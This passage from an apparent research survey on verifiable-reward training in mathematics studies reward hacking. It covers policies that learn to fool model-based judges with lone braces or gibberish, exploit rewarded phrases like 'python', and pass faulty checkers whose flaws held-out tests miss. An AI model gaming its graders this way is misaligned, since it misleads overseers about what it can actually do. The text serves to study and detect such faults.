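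The same distinction may explain why, in the runs by Huang and colleagues, only the run with the fine-tuned judge was hacked, even though the original judge was also easy to fool. When the researchers tested the judges with invented wrong answers, the original judge accepted empty symbols, such as a lone brace, 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time. The fine-tuned judge accepted empty symbols 30% of the time and gibberish only 11% of the time, yet its run was hacked by both kinds of answer. Such a test shows that a weakness exists, but not how soon a particular policy will find it. Chance also plays a part, since five of the ten MATH runs with the same judge did not collapse.

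Once a policy can produce a trigger, the trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage both matter. The conditional advantage is positive when the trigger tends to accompany correct answers. Egashira and colleagues tested this in 51 separate training runs, each rewarding OLMo3-7B for a different three-word phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency at start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
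|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The two phrases with negative values had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one, "reason step by step", caused a collapse, in which the policy learned to repeat the instruction without giving an answer. With "let me verify", the policy stopped using the phrase and learned the arithmetic. Both phrases with positive values led to a plateau.

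How reliably the exploit is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact verifier.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues showed this by halving the tolerant verifier's range, so that it accepted close estimates on only one side of the correct answer. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably pushes the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, which a symmetrical range does not do.

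### How many problems accept the same wrong answer

Updates on other problems can also raise or lower the probability of a wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this effect in a model small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. The task was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems, and the possible answers were the 100 strings from 00 to 99. The model had 101,706 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a small language model.

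In the main comparison, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from a different one for each problem to a single string, such as 97, for all 64. The verifier's false-positive rate was always 1 in 99.

To see why sharing matters, suppose that a fraction u of the problems accept 97 and that the policy's answers pass the verifier at a rate V on every problem. Measured against the average reward, 97 has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If every problem has equal influence on the shared parameters, the average push on 97 is:

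u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely when the fraction of problems on which it passes exceeds the policy's pass rate, which started at about 0.475 in this experiment. An answer that passed on half the problems would become slightly more likely at first, then less likely once more than half of the policy's answers passed. An answer that passed on every problem would never become less likely through this effect.

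In their actual model, Li and colleagues weight each problem by how likely the policy is to give the wrong answer there and by how strongly an update on that problem carries over to others. This weighted fraction replaces u. The calculation covers only one part of the update, and they found other parts about as large, so it indicates a direction but not a precise threshold. It is also narrower than the growth conditions of Moya and colleagues because it follows a single repeated answer.

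Before reinforcement learning, the policy's true accuracy was 44.1%, and accepted errors made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. With their standard choice of learning rate, Li and colleagues obtained these averages from ten runs of each kind:

| Problems accepting the same wrong answer | True accuracy | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 97.4% | 2.5% |
| 64 of 64 | 84.0% | 16.0% |

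When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, accuracy nearly doubled and the average hacked share rose slightly. That rise is uncertain because one of the ten runs ended with a hacked share of 56%, while the median was 11%, below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the hacked share increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Wrong answers that only one problem accepted still became rarer at that rate. With sampled GRPO, the hacked share also rose for the shared wrong answer, by 66 points, and fell by 10 points for the separate ones.

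The researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network to test whether shared parameters were responsible. The number of problems on which the verifier accepted the same answer then made almost no difference. Even when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the hacked share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9%.

Another experiment compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted a wrong answer shared across problems and a separate wrong answer for each problem. Each repair removed 64 pairs of a problem and an accepted wrong answer. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the separate answers led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward reached at least 97.3% in every case, so the training curve would not have shown a developer which repair had worked.

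The experiment has limits besides its size. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the model the wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and a shared error had to be the same two digits on every problem. In ordinary mathematics, an exploit may be a shared habit, such as estimating, that gives a different number on each problem. Very high learning rates also made the wrong answers that differed between problems more common, so an exploit can grow without being shared.

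### Inherited or amplified errors

These experiments are relevant to a dispute over whether the errors a verifier accepts are mostly inherited from the starting model or become more common through training.

The code experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is the strongest evidence that models inherit exploits from before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 tasks that persistently rewarded wrong programs, then examined the samples that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. On nine of the tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these samples as it was after training. On the task that rewarded the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs, so the policy had not settled on one exploit. A check before training also predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation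 of 0.80.

Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect inheritance. Suppose training finds the best possible policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The probability of each answer y to a problem x is then proportional to:

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For each problem, all accepted answers have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and does not change the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors.

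Inheritance in this sense still allows exploits and real ability to grow together. Suppose that on one problem the starting model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted error 3% of the time and a rejected answer the other 67%. If training removes the rejected answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors, correct answers rise to about 91% and accepted errors to about 9%. Accepted errors are then three times as common, but the hacked share of accepted answers hasn't changed. The dispute is therefore about whether training increases that share. Accuracy and the number of wrong answers that earn reward can both rise whether or not it does.

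Actual training often uses a weak penalty or none, and it adjusts shared parameters step by step instead of moving directly to the best policy. The arithmetic and logic experiments show that the hacked share can grow under these conditions. For example, when the verifier rewarded the word "python", Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. Simple inheritance could not cause that fall, because it never makes a correct answer less likely.

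Li and colleagues suggest that the two sides may have studied different kinds of fault. The weak MBPP tests accept different wrong programs on different tasks, so any one mistake goes unrewarded on most tasks. Editing the test file in *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, works on every problem. The lone brace that the mathematics judge accepted also appears to be this kind of exploit, since it does not depend on the question.

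The proposal fits these cases but remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the weighted fraction in the language-model experiments. It also fits one detail poorly, since wrong answers that few problems accepted became rarer at moderate learning rates in the multiplication task, whereas the hacked share in the code runs mostly stayed flat. The code runs also used short tasks and models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show what larger models would learn over longer training.

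## What a held-out test cannot show: shared graders, missing triggers and small samples

A held-out test uses new problems, but its grader may be the same one used in training. New problems rule out that the policy simply memorised the training answers, but they do not ensure that an exploit would lower the score.

### When the grader shares the verifier's faults

Suppose the policy answers unseen problems just as it answers training problems. Suppose also that the grader accepts every correct answer and a fraction *a* of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then:

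held-out accuracy = p_G + a × p_H

Here p_G is again the probability of a correct answer and p_H the probability of an accepted error. In the invented training run, the same policy would receive these held-out scores:

| Grader | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all the accepted errors (a = 0) | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Accepts half of them (a = 0.5) | 41% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Is the verifier itself (a = 1) | 42% | 75% | 85% |

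If the verifier also grades the held-out test, the held-out curve matches the reward and rises throughout, even though true accuracy falls by 10 points in the second stage. A different grader will also produce a rising curve in that stage if it accepts more than half of the added errors that the verifier accepts, because those errors grow by 20 points while correct answers fall by 10.

A different grading program can still share many of the training verifier's flaws. Huang and colleagues used Math-Verify as the rule-based part of their training verifiers and adapted their evaluation script from one by the Qwen team. They describe the two teams' checkers as roughly equal in performance, and both interpret LaTeX, the notation models use to write mathematics. When the policy learned to fool the model-based judge used in training, benchmark accuracy fell because the evaluation script did not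 include that judge. If the policy had instead exploited rules common to both checkers, accuracy might not have fallen.

Two checkers can agree on correct answers and still accept different errors, so overlap is also hard to judge from how often they agree. Xin compared four verifiers: two configurations of Math-Verify, a separate program that normalises and compares strings, and a "cascade" that tries an exact match, then a numerical test, then a symbolic one. When Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their value, the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of them. The string program and the cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the answers that both could judge, but they gave opposite verdicts on wrong answers that differed from a large reference number by one.

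A separate grader can be more lenient than the verifier. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on mathematics and science problems and accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference. If the reference is 809, that rule accepts every integer from 769 to 849.

### Faults that the test problems never trigger

Xin's audit, which Gupta and Joshi summarise in their survey, also shows how a test can miss a fault even with a perfect grader. Xin collected 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from existing mathematics datasets, and altered them in known ways. The verifier is wrong if it rejects an altered answer with the same value or accepts one with a different value. Nobody has to judge individual cases, so the audit could cover 307,420 verdicts.

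The four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Trivial differences caused many of the rejections. For Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after a fraction, caused 93% of the failures. Such false negatives can lower a model's starting score.

The important test of whether the verifiers accept wrong answers used answers that were off by one. Three verifiers rejected all of them. The cascade accepted those with a reference answer of 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, because it has a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand and so permits larger errors for larger answers. For a reference of one million, it would accept any number within 100.

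AIME could never reveal this fault, because its answers are integers from 0 to 999, as Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Any wrong integer differs from the reference by at least one part in 999, about ten times the tolerance. A policy that had learned to estimate only when answers were large would score just as well on AIME, however strict the grader. If the habit spread to smaller numbers, AIME accuracy would fall. A test with larger answers would also catch the habit, provided its grader was stricter than the cascade.

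An average error rate does not show this dependence on the problems. The cascade accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall because 206 of the 1,287 reference answers in that test were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on AIME answers and 100% on a set whose answers were all that large.

Xin did not train a policy, so the audit shows a fault that training could exploit, not that training did exploit it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found a similar fault in a verifier for tasks in scientific software, which accepted three of 800 invalid outputs. Two of the three were circuit values off by one unit but within the relative tolerance.

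### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Final-answer graders also give full credit to correct answers with faulty derivations. This makes a higher score weaker evidence of better mathematics, even though the accepted answers are correct.

Estimates of how often models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning vary widely. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students with competition experience checked solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models gave the right final answer to 117 of 146 competition problems, but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those cases. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. By contrast, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports very low reasoning scores for only 66 of 996 correct answers, or 6.6%.

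The difference partly reflects problem difficulty and the standard of proof. Ren and colleagues found that models used guessing, search or enumeration in place of the intended derivation in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Depending on the model, these shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct.

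Some of those shortcuts are valid mathematics. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root and searched nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but prime factorisation is unique, so the match proves the answer. Their automatic judge adds uncertainty too. On 300 expert-labelled solutions, it found 61% of the shortcuts, and the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged clean.

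Reinforcement learning can increase the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning as well as those with sound reasoning. In *FAPO* (2025), Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with final-answer rewards and used a larger model to check the reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of correct rollouts continued to have flawed reasoning. If that share stays constant while accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, correct answers with flawed reasoning rise from 9% to 18% of all answers. When the researchers treated flagged rollouts as wrong, AIME 2024 accuracy improved more slowly at first but ended higher than with final-answer rewards alone, which suggests that the flagged rollouts had problems beyond untidy writing.

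But a flawed written derivation does not prove that a model guessed. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on valid solutions to artificial word problems, in which a program can check every step. Within the range of difficulty used in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which were beyond that range, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid steps. Other models, trained on solutions copied from unrelated problems, never wrote a valid derivation but still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. These models must have done some useful computation that their written steps did not show.

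Guessing matters little for a single AIME attempt, since a random integer from 0 to 999 has a one in a thousand chance of being right. It matters much more for pass@k when k is large, because 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Mang and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model trained on final-answer rewards and found a pass@1024 of about 58% on AIME 2024. The figure fell to 26.7% when a stronger model also checked the reasoning. The model's guesses were not uniformly random, but a pass@1024 score on this exam is still weak evidence of problem-solving.

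Multiple-choice questions make guessing easy even in one attempt. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability of choosing the right option after flawed reasoning as:

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

In this formula, n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for other reasons, such as the weakness of the alternatives. Suppose a policy reasons correctly on 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. If it learns to eliminate two implausible options before guessing, it scores 40 + 60/2 = 70%, a gain of 15 points without solving any more problems. A held-out test with equally weak options would show the same gain.

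The same researchers trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and tested it on questions with ten options. It scored 39.9% after training with the weakest wrong options and 47.0% after training with the strongest. The developers of the models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them into open-ended ones. AIME questions have no options, so a policy would gain nothing there by eliminating wrong ones, and its score would not reveal that it had learned to do so.

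### Losses too small to see

Even when a strict grader meets the exploit, the resulting loss can disappear in noise. With one attempt at each of n problems and an accuracy of p, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This measures how far a score typically falls from the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar problems.

| Test | Problems | Assumed accuracy | Standard error |
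|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 70% | 2.0 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 50% | 7.9 points |
| AIME | 30 | 20% | 7.3 points |

An exploit that lowers accuracy by 2 points therefore has an effect no larger than one standard error on MATH-500 and less than a third of one on AIME. For a 2-point difference between two models to equal two standard errors, each model would need to answer a different set of 4,200 problems, assuming 70% accuracy. Fewer problems are needed if both models answer the same ones, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

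Researchers can reduce the noise by sampling each problem many times. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) evaluated three models four times each and found a standard deviation between rounds of 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 on MATH. In *TGRL* (2026), averages over 16 samples per problem still typically varied by 1 to 4 points on AIME and AMC. With 32 samples, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024. Hardware can also affect scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* obtained different MATH-500 scores on different computing clusters with the same model, seeds and decoding settings.

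If an exploit needs a feature that occurs in one problem in 50, a random set of 30 problems has a 55% chance of containing no problem with that feature. In that case, sampling a thousand answers to each problem would not reveal the exploit, because more samples do not add problems.

Chance also affects training itself, which matters when researchers estimate how much an exploit has lowered accuracy by comparing a run with one that used an exact verifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. By its calculation, a reliable claim of a 2-point difference would then need about 99 runs of each kind, and a 5-point difference would need 16. Other set-ups vary less. *Consensus as Privileged Context* reports a spread of only 0.3 points over three training runs.

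Averaging several benchmarks is not a reliable fix. If MATH-500 and AIME count equally, the standard error of their average is 3.8 points under the assumptions above, almost twice that of MATH-500 alone. Averaging can also make a large loss on one benchmark look smaller. In the Skywork-OR1 experiment by Huang and colleagues, the hacked run scored 5.8 points below the run with rules alone on AIME 2024. The difference was 0.2 points on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems that both runs had nearly mastered. The average difference over six benchmarks was 3.2 points.

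Reporting only the best checkpoint biases the result upward. If ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. Reporting only that checkpoint also hides any later collapse. Even with perfect measurement, the best checkpoint may contain an exploit. In the invented run, the middle stage would score highest under a strict grader, although 20% of its accepted answers are wrong. If the verifier served as grader, the highest score would come from the late stage, where 41% of accepted answers are wrong.

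### Whether 99% precision is enough

Supporters of rule-based verifiers can argue that these checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so there are no exploits for a held-out test to miss. Huang and colleagues tested three such checkers on four mathematics datasets. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was above 99% in every case but one, where Math-Verify reached 98.8%. Precision equals 1 − q, where q is the hacked share, so these figures would leave almost no room for an exploit if they held throughout training.

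Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on a fixed set of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct. They did not train that model against the verifiers. The model's high accuracy alone can make a verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, higher than it would be for a weaker model. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 3.6% of wrong ones. Even before any exploit develops, its precision is 99% for a model that is right 80% of the time but only 86% for a model that is right 20% of the time.

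Training then changes which wrong answers the policy gives, and a verifier's precision on a fixed set of answers may reveal little about this. In the same study, the hybrid verifier that the policy later hacked had a precision of 98.3% on fixed answers to DeepScaleR problems, almost the same as the 98.6% of the hybrid with the original judge. Those answers contained too few lone braces and strings of gibberish, if any, to expose the difference between the two verifiers.

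Rules have an advantage over judges of this kind, because text that gets a language model to accept a wrong answer has no effect on an exact comparison. In the run with rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks, which is better evidence than the precision figure because it comes from the policy's own answers. It is not conclusive, because wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers can cancel out. If 60% of answers are correct and the rules reject 6% of those, the reward falls to 56.4%. If the rules also accept wrong answers amounting to 3.6% of all answers, the reward returns to 60%, the same as a perfect judge would give.

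Rules can also fail in ways a policy can reliably repeat, as the cascade does with large numbers and the rule-based logic verifier did when models listed labels. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed outputs. They suspect such audits understate how often a policy in training produces exploitable errors, but say nobody has measured this directly.

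## Accuracy gains from random and incorrect rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Even with a perfect grader and thousands of new problems, a rising held-out score would show that the policy had improved, but not that the verifier's judgements of correctness had caused the improvement. Researchers can test whether they did by repeating the training with random or incorrect judgements.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on problems from DeepScaleR, with 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They changed only the reward between runs.

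### Five ways to compute the reward

Each rollout earned either 1 or 0, according to one of these rules:

- **Ground truth:** the answer matches the reference answer, as in ordinary RLVR.
- **Majority vote:** the answer matches the one that the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts, which may be wrong.
- **Format:** the rollout contains a box with something in it, whether or not the contents are right.
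- **Random:** a coin toss comes up heads.
- **Incorrect:** the answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong. For this run, the researchers kept only the problems on which the majority vote had failed.

Suppose most of the 64 attempts at the even-number counting problem had given the answer 10,001. Under the incorrect reward, the rollout that miscounted would earn 1 and the one that counted correctly would earn 0. Shao and colleagues call the random and incorrect rewards spurious because they are unrelated or negatively related to correctness.

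Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Every reward raised that score.

| Reward | Gain in points | Final accuracy | Share of the ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 29.1 | 78.5% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5% | 93% |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 73.5% | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 74% |
| Format | 13.8 | 63.2% | 47% |

Accuracy rose more slowly with the random reward than with the others. After 150 steps, the model had reached 65.0% with random rewards and 78.2% with ground-truth rewards. When Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, they still reported the 21.4-point and 29.1-point gains, but added that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

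Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points, after an initial period of drift, when the probability of a random reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5. At a probability of 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain any reward, so nearly every problem gives the update no signal. At a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and the model did not change.

Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the accuracy gains must have another cause. Even when most rewarded answers are correct, unrewarded answers are just as likely to be correct. GRPO scores rollouts against each other, so correct and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero.

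### Older and newer competition problems

All five rewards also raised the model's accuracy on AMC problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved less with random rewards. Its scores took more than 100 steps to rise, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with ground-truth rewards, 10.3 with the format reward and 10.2 with each of the spurious rewards. Ground truth kept a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. On a 30-problem exam, 4.5 points is less than one and a half problems.

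The 2025 exam appeared after the release of every model in the study, so none of them could have seen its problems in earlier training. Shao and colleagues suspect that its questions are less similar to what Qwen had learned, which would leave less existing knowledge for spurious rewards to bring out. The difference could also arise because Qwen had already seen the older problems.

### The same rewards on other models

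Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which lack the extra mathematics training, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. But spurious rewards nearly always left Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models unchanged or made them worse. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards.

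Two published training methods also improved Qwen2.5-Math but, with few exceptions, not models from other families. One rewards the model for matching its own majority answer on the test problems, and the other trains on a single problem with a correct answer. The single-problem method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, close to the gain from the full training set.

This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Since a random reward can raise Qwen's score on an older benchmark, a gain there is not enough to show that a new reward works.

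Accuracy can also stay flat when the reward is informative. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any of the rewards they tried, including ground truth. They suggest that the model had already gained what this kind of training could give it.

### Python code that never runs

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math responds so readily to these rewards, Shao and colleagues looked at how it answers problems. Before training on these rewards, the model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it wrote out the output it predicted. They call this code reasoning.

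In one example, the model was asked to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. The method can also fail. When the model was asked to write 999 in base six, it wrote a sound program but predicted the output as 4323 instead of 4343.

Code reasoning was associated with correct answers in some models and wrong answers in others. The last column below shows the results of forcing each untrained model to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

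| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

Most of the other models never wrote code unprompted. Forcing them to do so usually hurt, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

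Adding a single sentence at the start of the answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Training with spurious rewards also made the model use code more often. The share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps under most of the rewards, and it rose more gradually to 95.6% under the random reward.

If accuracy with and without code had stayed at its starting values, raising the share of responses with code from 65.0% to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score by about 10 points. That is roughly half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

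Shao and colleagues also followed individual problems. After 150 steps with random rewards, accuracy on the problems that had switched from plain language to code had risen from 23.9% to 69.0%. On problems that the model answered with code both before and after, accuracy fell by about 3 points. Their counts for each reward give the share of the net gain that came from problems where the model switched to code:

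| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Share of gain from switching to code |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 50% |
| Incorrect | 73.6% | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% |

The average is 58%. These shares are calculated as if the switch caused every improvement on the problems concerned, although other changes in the model may also have helped.

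Training with ground truth improved accuracy in a different way. The model used code more often at first, then less, and by step 150 it had switched from code to plain language on 160 problems and from plain language to code on 72. The largest part of the gain came from 103 problems that the model answered in plain language both before and after training, where accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. Similar accuracy curves can therefore result from different changes in the policy.

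### Rewarding and penalising Python

To test whether code caused the accuracy gains or was only correlated with them, Shao and colleagues also changed the reward to encourage or discourage code. In one set of runs, a rollout received a reward of 1 if it contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers. Its accuracy rose by at least as much as when the researchers forced it to begin its answers with Python. Most other models improved little with the same reward.

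This run shows that reward and held-out accuracy can both rise while a model learns an exploit. Writing "python" earned reward for wrong answers as well as right ones, and training made the model do it almost every time. The accuracy gain still consisted of correct answers. If the final score was near the 64.4% from prompting, more than a third of the answers containing "python" were wrong.

Rewarding the same word had the opposite effect in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. This fits their account of conditional advantage, because Qwen2.5-Math's code tended to accompany correct answers. The same exploit can therefore raise accuracy in one model and destroy it in another, depending on what else the model does when it uses the exploit.

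Shao and colleagues then penalised code by withholding the reward from any rollout that contained "python". Under this rule:

- The format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
- The incorrect reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, but its gains on AMC and AIME were smaller.
- Ground truth still produced gains.
- OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had got worse with the format and incorrect rewards, now gained 8.9 and 5.5 points.

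Code reasoning therefore explains only part of the gains. Repetition is another habit that training can easily change. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo models do, and a reward for avoiding repeated text also improved their scores on MATH-500 and AMC, although this reward, too, did not depend on whether the answer was right.

### How much noise a reward can carry

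Random rewards are the extreme case of a verifier that makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe the cases in between with an index, J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate for a correct answer and the false-positive rate for a wrong one. J is the first average minus the second.

An exact verifier has a J of 1. If 40% of its verdicts are reversed at random, both error rates are 0.4 and J is 0.2. A verifier that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, even if the coin is biased, and one that is always wrong has a J of −1. In the theory of random errors by Rad and colleagues, the policy learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and collapses if J is negative. When J is positive, its value also determines how fast the policy learns.

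Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how much noise training can tolerate by reversing the reward on a fraction of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn.

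The noise lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, although the reward favoured wrong answers on two questions in five. Without the clean run for comparison, no one could tell from a score of 72.02% how often the verifier had erred. The size of the gain calls for caution, however, because Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% on MATH-500 for the same untrained model. The starting score of 4.82% therefore probably reflects the test conditions as well as the model's ability.

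In other experiments, reversed rewards did more harm. In the same study by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also cite work in which reversing just 10% of individual rewards, instead of the rewards for whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

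The kind of error matters even when J stays the same. In the programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, the score was 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The index J does not reliably predict accuracy gains from spurious rewards. The random reward, a coin toss, has a J of zero, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points when trained on it. The incorrect reward has a negative J because a correct answer never matches a wrong reference, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J equals minus the false-positive rate. The model still gained 24.1 points from this reward.

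One reason is that the incorrect reward violates the theory's assumption by rewarding one particular wrong answer to each problem rather than wrong answers in general. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the correct ones, so the reward still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. The reward may also act like a format reward, because the checker must find an answer before it can match it.

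Some of the "wrong" references may have been right. Gupta and Joshi summarise work in which Zhu and Kang built a similar set from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, and 16.4% of those answers were correct. The published references were incomplete, or the checker had missed an equivalent form. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training entirely on a model's wrong answers lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 9.0 points, compared with the 5-point gap between incorrect and ground-truth rewards that Shao and colleagues found. Wrong references may therefore do more harm than the earlier result suggests.

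### What the rise is evidence for

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the reward measures correctness, and the strength of the evidence is the ratio:

P(accuracy rises | the reward measures correctness) / P(accuracy rises | it does not)

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose under all five rewards. A rise is therefore about as likely with a worthless reward as with a correct one, and it provides almost no information about the reward. For OLMo2-7B, accuracy rose substantially only with the ground-truth reward, so a substantial rise is much more informative. Higher accuracy is thus weak evidence that a reward measures correctness, unless other experiments show that a worthless reward would not have raised accuracy for the same model on the same test.

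The size of the gain is weak evidence of which reward was used, since ground truth gave the largest gain. But a researcher cannot tell from a 21-point gain alone whether the reward came from a coin toss, a noisy verifier, or a sound verifier used in a shorter training run. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that a verifier with bugs may similarly push a policy towards whatever bias the implementation has, such as a preference for answers of a certain length.

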